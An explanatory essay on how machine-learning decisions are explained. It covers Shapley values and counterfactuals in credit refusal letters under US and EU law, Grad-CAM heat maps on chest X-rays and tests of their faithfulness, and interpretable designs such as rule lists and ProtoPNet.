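Suppose the average score is 600. It is 560 when the program reveals only the applicant's debt, 580 when it reveals only her credit history, and 520 when it reveals both. Revealing her debt first lowers the score by 40 points, from 600 to 560, and revealing it second lowers the score by 60, from 580 to 520. Debt's contribution is the average of these changes, −50. Her history lowers the score by 20 points when revealed first and 40 when revealed second, so its contribution is −30. The two contributions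 add up to −80, the difference between her score and the average. Each factor lowers the score more when revealed second because this model deducts more points for debt when the applicant has a poor history, and the averaging splits that extra deduction equally between the two factors.

The lender then ranks the factors and puts the top ones into words, leaving out the numbers. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes some of the phrases on the regulation's sample form, such as "length of employment" and "bankruptcy". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the regulation, states in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" without saying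 that the residence was too short. Our applicant might therefore read only "level of debt" and "credit history".

### The choice of comparison group

The calculation above compared her with all applicants. The lender could equally compare her with approved applicants only, whose scores average 640.

| | All applicants | Approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 600 | 640 |
| With her debt alone | 560 | 610 |
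| With her credit history alone | 580 | 580 |
| With both | 520 | 520 |
| Contribution of debt | −50 | −45 |
| Contribution of credit history | −30 | −75 |

In the second column, debt lowers her score by 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, an average of 45. Credit history lowers it by 60 if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, an average of 75. Credit history is now the main reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. The approved applicants in this example differ from the rest mainly by their better credit histories, so her missed payments stand out when she is compared with them.

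With only two factors, the letter would mention both, whichever comparison group was used. But a real model may use dozens, and the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. The comparison group, usually called the baseline, can then determine which factors the letter mentions.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to measure how much the reasons for a refusal depend on the baseline, the group of people with whom a refused applicant is compared. They trained a model, set a cutoff that refused the riskiest 20 percent, and computed Shapley values for 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. Each baseline consisted of 50 people who had narrowly passed. When they switched from 50 picked at random to the 50 most similar to the applicant, the leading reason changed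 for 32 percent of the applicants. When they instead kept the random group and replaced the trained model with the true formula they had used to generate the defaults, the leading reason changed for 7 percent. In this simulation, the choice of baseline affected the reasons much more than the model's errors did.

One simulated applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53 percent of his credit card limit. The random group also used 53 percent on average, so card use contributed nothing to his low score, and missed payments accounted for the whole gap between his score and the group's. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, but they used only 27 percent of their limits on average. When he was compared with them, card use accounted for about two thirds of the gap. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because changing the comparison group changed the explanation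 by an unusually large amount. They also built strong interactions between factors into their data, so the 32 percent is not an estimate for any real lender.

A program also has to avoid making the model score impossible records, such as one that combines someone else's card balance with the applicant's own limit and percentage used. Sudjianto and Burakov solve this by changing balance, limit and percentage together as one group, but a large contribution from the group does not show which of the three the letter should name.

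Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for comparing a refused applicant with a baseline just above the approval cutoff. The refusal letter is meant to explain why the lender refused her when it could have approved her, and people who narrowly qualified show the standard she missed. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, described by Nair and colleagues (2022) in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. The method compares the applicant with a single reference profile. That profile can be near the cutoff, but the researchers' illustration uses one at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Comparing her with such a strong applicant may highlight shortcomings that would not have prevented approval.

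### LIME and the smallest change that would reverse the decision

Shapley values divide the difference between an applicant's score and the average among the facts in her application. LIME estimates how her score would change if those facts changed slightly. It fits a linear formula to altered copies of her application, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The formula might show that each extra $1,000 of debt lowers her score by 5 points, but this holds only for small changes. If her debt is well above $8,000 and the model applies its maximum penalty to any debt over that amount, owing slightly less would make no difference. LIME could then give debt a weight near zero even if debt accounted for most of the difference between her score and the average. The formula's weights also depend on how widely the program varies the copies, and they may change from one run to the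 next because the copies are drawn at random.

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision. For example, the lender might tell our applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had owed $1,000 instead of $9,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a lender can provide them without disclosing its model. If x is her application and f is the model, the program looks for the altered application x′ that

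minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 620,

where d measures the distance between the two applications.

To compare a change in dollars with a change in missed payments, the program needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by a measure of how much that feature varies among people, then add the results to get a distance. Suppose debt typically varies by $4,000 and missed payments by one. Cutting the applicant's debt by $8,000 then has a distance of 2. Suppose she would also qualify with $4,000 less debt and no missed payments instead of two. That change has a distance of 1 + 2 = 3, so the program reports the first option. But if missed payments typically varied by four, the second option would have a distance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the program would report it instead. Which change counts as smallest therefore depends on a scale that the applicant isn't shown.

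A counterfactual gives the applicant a definite target. It is also a precise claim about the model, which anyone with access to the model can test by entering the altered application. Confirming that no smaller change would have worked is harder. The applicant can't run the model, but she can compare the debt figure with her statements and dispute it if it is wrong.

The explanation about debt leaves out her missed payments, although they lowered her score. If the credit bureau recorded them by mistake, nothing in the explanation would prompt her to check. Many different changes would usually reverse a refusal, so a lender could report an innocuous one and leave out a factor it would prefer not to discuss. The target may also be impossible to reach, since she cannot undo a missed payment. If she borrows elsewhere to pay off her cards, she changes other parts of her record. Unless the lender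 commits to the target, meeting it does not guarantee approval, because the lender may be using a different model by the time she applies again.

A refusal letter based on Shapley values can omit the factor that a counterfactual would identify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 units to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 units each to credit history and card use, so a letter that lists only the two largest factors gives missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would lower the risk by 4 units, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the card use figure was wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

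They also give a case that favours Shapley values. Suppose a lender applies a penalty if either of two bad facts is present, and the applicant has both. Changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so a method that tests factors one at a time gives neither any weight. Shapley values split the penalty between the two facts.

### Disagreement and impossibility

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often ran into conflicting explanations. They then applied six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four data sets, one of them about German loan applicants. They measured how many top features two methods shared and whether the methods gave these features the same order and sign, and found that the methods often disagreed. In an online study,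 they showed practitioners conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and many resolved the conflict by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. LIME and SHAP can both be right about an applicant whose debt is far above average but for whom small changes in debt don't affect the model's output. The disagreement becomes a problem when a lender or auditor treats the two as measurements of the same thing and chooses between them by how plausible they look.

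Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers methods that are *complete*, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, and *linear*, meaning that the contributions for the sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each. SHAP has both properties. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is fairly rich, as it easily is for neural networks, and that the user wants to know how the model behaves near one input. Under these assumptions, a user with the attributions can answer some questions about the model no more reliably than by guessing at random.

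Suppose, for example, that a score depends only on the number of credit cards, and an applicant with four cards scores 560 against an average of 600. Completeness fixes the contribution of her cards at −40. A fifth card might raise her score to 580 in one model and lower it to 540 in another, even if both models have an average of 600. The contribution is −40 in both, so she cannot use that figure to decide whether to open another account.

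The theorem concerns what attributions can guarantee across all models of a certain kind, so it doesn't show that they mislead about most real credit models, where more debt usually does lower the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For the applicant with four cards, this means changing the number of cards to five and reading the new score.

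Researchers cannot simply settle such disputes with a test of faithfulness, because Shanklin and colleagues show that the tests also conflict. *Sufficiency* measures whether the factors named in an explanation produce the output on their own. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the output drops without them. Suppose a lender adds 4 units of risk for an applicant who has either a bankruptcy or a foreclosure, and another 4 for one who has both a short credit history and high card use. An applicant with all four problems has a risk of 8. The bankruptcy alone would produce 4 units, but removing it changes nothing, because the foreclosure still triggers the penalty. The short history alone would produce nothing, but removing it takes away 4 units. An explanation that names the bankruptcy therefore scores better on sufficiency, while one that names the short history scores better on comprehensiveness.

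Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible between three common tests, but they don't show how often these happen in practice. They cite Azzolin and colleagues (2025), who concluded that faithfulness may not be a sensible design goal, at least for neural networks that process graphs. Shanklin and colleagues are less pessimistic. They think the requirement to be "faithful" is incomplete until a lender or auditor specifies what the explanation claims and defends that choice for the purpose at hand. The section on heat maps below describes another kind of test, which scrambles the model itself.

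A lender can avoid part of the problem by using the same baseline for all its letters and a simpler model. In a traditional scorecard, each factor earns a number of points that doesn't depend on the other factors. The order in which a program reveals the facts then makes no difference, and a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for it minus the average in the comparison group. The applicant can also read off the scorecard how a fifth credit card would change her score. The ranking of reasons still depends on the comparison group, so although a fixed baseline makes the letters consistent with one another, the lender has to justify the baseline it chose.

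### American law

Regulation B mainly requires a lender's reasons to be faithful. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It is not specific enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet the lender's internal standards.

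The interpretation lets the lender select reasons using either of two baselines. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, or below the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. The two baselines can produce different reasons, and both lists are then acceptable. The interpretation doesn't require the lender to tell the applicant which baseline it used.

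The regulation doesn't require lenders to support the reasons they give. Under its official interpretation, they must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The notice also gives her only limited help in contesting the decision. A factor name alone can prompt her to check her credit report for mistakes, but it doesn't show how far she fell short. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress wanted these notices to help people correct errors and improve their applications, and also to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate.

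The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), stated that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons even if its model is complex. The second, from 2023, warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the sample form when it was not the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*.

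Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, even though the circular was withdrawn. The National Consumer Law Center notes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the withdrawal covered 67 documents, mostly because of a new policy against issuing guidance, and that the withdrawal notice did not dispute any of their conclusions. A CFPB rule of April 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal results, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the rule left the notice requirements in place. A lender that cannot work out why its model refused someone therefore still cannot comply with the regulation, although there is no longer a circular that says so explicitly.

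### European law

In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract for 10 euros a month to a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court held that the agency had violated this right. The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

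CK then tried to have the judgment enforced, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether this information was accurate.

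In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The agency also had to explain why the favourable score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

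The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful, but the Court treats faithfulness as a means to the right's main purpose, which is to enable people to express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. This requires more than Regulation B, under which naming a factor is enough. The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must let CK check for herself that it is accurate, but the Court did not include this in its answer. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule that trade secrets prevail was incompatible with this. A regulator or court may therefore be able to check an explanation when the applicant cannot.

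These GDPR rights cover decisions based solely on automated processing. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it to make the final decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will cover some of the remaining cases, in which a person makes the decision with help from a system. Someone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies to high-risk systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The Act's preamble adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising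 their rights, so Article 86 is mainly about contesting decisions. Unlike Regulation B, it doesn't mention the factors actually scored, although an explanation that misdescribed the system's role could hardly be meaningful.

A refused applicant probably can't count on the right to an explanation in Article 86 before December 2027. The Act originally set the starting date at August 2, 2026. National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since July 27, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so an applicant could argue that she has had the right since August 2026. But it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the postponement appears to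 include the rules for classifying them.

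## Heat maps on chest X-rays

A program that reads chest X-rays works with pixels, and the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Developers often explain the program's findings with a *heat map*, also called a saliency map, laid over the X-ray. The warmest colours mark the areas that did most to raise the score for a condition such as pneumonia. If the red area covers a cloudy patch in the lung, a doctor will naturally assume that the program reported pneumonia because of the patch, but that may not be the reason, and the patch may not be pneumonia either.

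### How Grad-CAM draws the map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the best-known methods for making heat maps. It works on convolutional neural networks, which process an image in layers. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern appears. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because it responds to fairly complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still records their positions, which later layers usually lose.

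The program first computes gradients. For each cell of each feature map, the gradient is the rate at which the pneumonia score would rise if the number in that cell increased slightly. Averaging the gradients over a whole feature map k gives that map a single weight,

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

where y is the pneumonia score, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the number in row i and column j of the map, and Z is the number of cells. The program then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces any negative total with zero:

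L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ ),

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps with four cells each. The gradients for map 1, in the order of the table below, are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so its weight is 0.5. The gradients for map 2 are −0.2, −0.4, −0.1 and −0.5, so its weight is −0.3. Because this weight is negative, the pattern map 2 records counts against pneumonia.

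| Part of the image | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.3 × map 2 | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Upper right | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Lower left | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lower right | 0 | 3 | −0.9 | 0 |

The program stretches this grid over the X-ray and colors the upper left red and the lower left a slightly warm shade. Real grids are finer than this one but still coarse. In VGG, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 × 14 cells. On an X-ray that covers 35 centimetres, each cell would be 2.5 centimetres wide, which is larger than many lung nodules.

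Grad-CAM removes the negative totals because it is meant to show only what raises the score. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects in the picture. But the step also hides evidence against a finding. In the example, the lower right lowers the pneumonia score, yet it looks as blank as an area that had no effect. Averaging the gradients also loses information. The score is most sensitive to map 1 in the upper left, where the gradient is 0.8, but the formula gives map 1 a weight of 0.5 everywhere.

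Other methods trace the gradient all the way back to the pixels and produce much sharper pictures. One of them, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative gradients at each layer. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation result by the Grad-CAM map, so the explanation for a tiger cat shows the stripes and ears instead of a blob over the animal.

### Scrambling the network

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back until nothing learned was left. At each stage they redrew the maps and measured how similar they were to the originals, for example by whether the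 same pixels still ranked as most important. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, but not on X-rays.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the network degraded, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when the network could no longer recognise anything. The guided methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. On a chest X-ray, either guided method would probably trace the ribs and the outline of the heart whatever the network had learned.

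In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. These networks could only guess on new images. If a method draws the same map for such a network as for a properly trained one, the map can't explain how the image relates to the label. For the networks trained on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, while the Grad-CAM maps broke into pieces.

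Looking at the maps is a poor substitute for these tests. Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, multiply gradients by pixel values. In one test, the shape of a photographed bird therefore remained visible in the map after several stages of scrambling the model's weights. By then the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, no longer matched those in the original map.

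A method that fails the test is unfit for explaining what a network learned, but passing doesn't guarantee that a method is faithful. A program that used the network's weights only to generate a random pattern of dots would pass. Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure used. By structural similarity, which compares how alike two pictures look, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

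The test's result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. With these pictures, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, and their maps highlighted whichever object determined the label. When a picture has a single object on an empty background, almost any map will highlight that object, so an unchanged map is weaker evidence against the method. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image classifier, whose maps changed greatly when the weights were random.

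### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

A doctor reading an X-ray may care more about whether the map marks the disease. Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues tested this in 2022. Their study, described in Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, covered seven saliency methods and ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from X-rays, such as lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. Radiologists outlined the signs of disease on a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. A separate group of radiologists marked the same images to show how closely one expert's marks match another's.

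The team scored each map in two ways. The overlap is the area that the map and the outline share divided by the area that either covers. If a map covers 20 square centimetres, the outline covers 10 and they share 6, the overlap is 6/24, or 0.25. The hit rate is the percentage of images in which the hottest point of the map falls inside the outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small signs and those with complicated shapes.

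Grad-CAM located objects imprecisely even in everyday photographs. When Selvaraju and colleagues used it to draw a box around the main object in each picture, the result was wrong for 56.5 percent of the pictures. That figure includes the 30.4 percent in which the network had named the wrong object.

The radiologist comparison measures whether a map would help someone find the disease, but not whether the map is faithful, because the network may have relied on something other than the disease. A *shortcut* is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no medical connection to it. *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents a newer chest X-ray classifier, illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about detecting fractures. One method highlights the laterality marker, the letter that labels the left or right side on an X-ray, and another highlights the bones. A radiologist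 would find the second map more sensible. But if the network relied on the marker, perhaps because a hospital with many fracture patients used a distinctive one, the first map is faithful and the second is misleading.

A map can also overlap little with a radiologist's outline even when both are correct and the network uses a good cue. For an enlarged heart, radiologists tend to outline the whole organ, while saliency methods typically highlight only the edges that distinguish it from a normal heart.

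A researcher can test whether the highlighted area influenced the score by changing the image and running the network again. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* did this on chest X-rays by keeping only part of each image, chosen according to a saliency map, and recording the network's score as that part grew. The paper summarises each method by the area under the resulting curve, which is larger if the score recovers from less of the image. Guided Integrated Gradients reached 0.735, but Grad-CAM reached only 0.594, below the 0.683 for a random choice of areas.

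By this measure, random areas preserved the finding better than the ones Grad-CAM marked. The researchers advise caution about the measure because it disagreed with a related measure and with their own visual judgement. Visual judgement is a weak reason, given the results of Adebayo and colleagues. A better reason is that an X-ray with most of its content missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to the gaps. Shapley values have the same problem with the impossible loan records described in the previous section.

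### Biased advice with and without heat maps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image explanations help clinicians catch a model's bad advice. Regulators had recommended explanations to protect against model errors.

The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see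 the predictions alone and 226 to see them with image explanations.

Without AI, the participants' diagnoses were accurate 73.0 percent of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

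The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by far more than the standard model raised it. Adding explanations to the biased model's predictions improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may therefore have slightly reduced accuracy or prevented more than half of the loss, so the trial neither demonstrated a benefit nor ruled one out. Even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians would have done better without the biased model.

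According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations exposed the bias. In patients over 80, for instance, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is irrelevant to these diagnoses. The clinicians saw these highlights but still did not recover from the bad advice. They may not have known what a red area over bone meant, or may not have expected a medical AI system to rely on something so irrelevant. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these possibilities.

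The trial measured what clinicians do with explanations, so it is evidence about verifiability. It was a survey with written cases, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The participants were not radiologists, who might read the maps more critically.

### One patient or many

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning for health, and her co-authors argued that present explanations can help people study a model in general but not judge its advice about one patient. They said a doctor often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular case and has to rely on intuition. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) restates this argument and replies to it. Suppose the red area of a heat map covers a cloudy patch in the lower lung. The same area contains ribs and part of the heart's border, and possibly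 a wire from a monitor. The map shows only a location, so the doctor has to supply the reason, and she is likely to pick the one that fits the diagnosis.

In a 2020 talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi warned that explanations can lead doctors to trust an AI system too much. She also reported that medical experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from AI, but the advice influenced their decisions just as much.

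Cinà and colleagues accept much of this objection for images. They write that if a map highlights a kidney, we don't know whether the network recognised a kidney or responded to something else in the same place. They think the objection is weaker for health records, where an explanation can name a glucose reading and a doctor can judge whether it matters. They also argue that developers can use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before anyone spends money on a trial.

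For example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in photographs, but its accuracy on a new test set was only 82 percent. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. Most of the doctors in the training photographs were men and most of the nurses were women, so it had learned to use gender as a shortcut. After the team balanced the training photographs by gender and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90 percent.

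Developers are in a much better position to use heat maps than the clinicians in the Michigan trial. They can compare maps from hundreds of patients, and a red area over bone that looks like a quirk in one X-ray becomes suspicious when it keeps appearing in older patients. They can also test what a map suggests. If it highlights a laterality marker, they can cover the marker, run the network again and see whether the finding disappears. Ghassemi herself recommends explanations for audits, so she disagrees with Cinà and colleagues mainly about using them at the bedside.

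Heat maps will still miss some shortcuts. If one hospital treats sicker patients and its machine produces slightly darker images, a network could learn to associate darkness with disease. The whole image is darker, so a heat map has no particular place to highlight. Developers would have to find this shortcut another way, such as by testing the network on images from other hospitals.

### Later studies and newer designs

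Later clinical studies have not provided much stronger evidence for using heat maps in patient care. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight studies, 15.7 percent of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction, and to 88.5 percent with the map, but the second gain was not statistically significant. The three conditions always came in the same order, so practice may explain some of the final 0.8-point gain.

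Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM explanations as understandable and trustworthy. These ratings are evidence of plausibility and are consistent with the Michigan result, since people can find a map trustworthy and still miss errors in the advice.

Developers can also produce counterfactual explanations for images, as lenders can for refused loans, which let viewers compare a scan with an altered version of it. In a randomised study of 118 people, those who saw counterfactual images reported better understanding, trust and satisfaction than those who saw explanations from LIME or another attribution method. But the participants weren't medical experts, and their ratings don't measure whether they could identify a wrong diagnosis.

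Some developers build the classifier so that the map is part of the computation, rather than drawing it afterwards. *MedicalPatchNet* divides a chest X-ray into patches, uses a neural network to score each patch separately, and combines the scores into the finding. The map displays these scores, so developers don't need gradients to estimate how much each patch contributed. This makes the map faithful about location, but the doctor still can't see what the network responded to inside each patch. The design also has difficulty with signs that depend on distant parts of the image. For example, radiologists usually judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest, and a small patch does not contain both.

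## Image classifiers built on prototypes and named concepts

MedicalPatchNet shows a doctor where a network found evidence, but not what the evidence was. Two other designs are meant to identify the evidence itself. A *prototype network* compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures and adds up the similarities. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates named attributes, such as the colour of a wing, and computes its answer from those estimates alone. Researchers have tested both mainly on photographs of birds.

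### The case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the best-known argument for building models that people can read. By an explanation she means a second, simpler model that imitates a black box. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the simple model matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box.
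2. If it doesn't match everywhere, it is wrong about some inputs. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time.
3. A person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones, so she can't trust it, or the black box behind it.
4. A model that is interpretable by design provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.
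5. Such a model need not be less accurate.
6. People should therefore use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

The claim that explanations must be wrong somewhere is true of simple models meant to imitate a black box on every input, but not of narrower statements, such as a counterfactual explanation of a refused loan. A developer can also run the simple model and the black box on the same case and discard the explanation if their outputs differ.

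But a model and its imitation can produce similar outputs for different reasons. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal record, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both factors are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation that used race could predict the model's outputs fairly well. Its explanation to a judge would then be that the model predicts an arrest because the man is black, which is false. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

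Whether interpretable models are less accurate is an empirical question, and Rudin's evidence is best for data that come as a table of meaningful facts. CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of rules, produced this model for predicting an arrest within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
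- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison doesn't show that short rules match the best machine-learning models. A 2018 credit-scoring contest came closer to testing that. The organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, and according to Rudin, the interpretable models performed just as well.

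Rudin also gives a general reason to expect this. A finite data set usually allows many different models that are about equally accurate, which she calls a *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a readable model. The argument makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because a large set may contain no readable models, or only ones that nobody can find, and Rudin only suspects that large sets are common. She grants that some field might need a complete black box, though she had not come across one.

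Interpretable models also take more expertise and computing time to build, and a company can hardly charge for a four-line model that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of the rule would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

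Images are a harder case for her because deep networks are much more accurate on them. Her main example of an interpretable image classifier is ProtoPNet.

### Comparing birds with prototypes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained ProtoPNet to recognise 200 species of bird, using a collection of 11,788 photographs known as CUB. The network classifies a new photograph in four steps:

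1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of a few hundred numbers that describe what the network detected around that position.
2. ProtoPNet compares every cell with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. A prototype is a list of the same length, copied from one cell of a training photograph.
3. For each prototype it keeps only the closest cell and converts the distance d into a similarity, s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps s finite.
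4. It multiplies the similarities by weights, adds them up for each species and picks the species with the highest total.

If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.02 gives a similarity of 3.9, and a squared distance of 0.3 gives 1.5. Chen and colleagues report similar scores in one example, where part of a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against the head of another clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. In another example, a bird's head scored 6.499 against a red-bellied woodpecker's head, and its wing scored 4.392 against that species' wing. If both prototypes have a weight of 1, they add 10.891 to the total for red-bellied woodpecker. The user sees each prototype beside the matching part of the new photograph.

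The program learns the prototypes during training, without a person picking out typical heads and wings. It adjusts the network so that each photograph has some cell close to a prototype of its own species, and its cells are far from the prototypes of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a real photograph of that species, so that it has an image to show the user.

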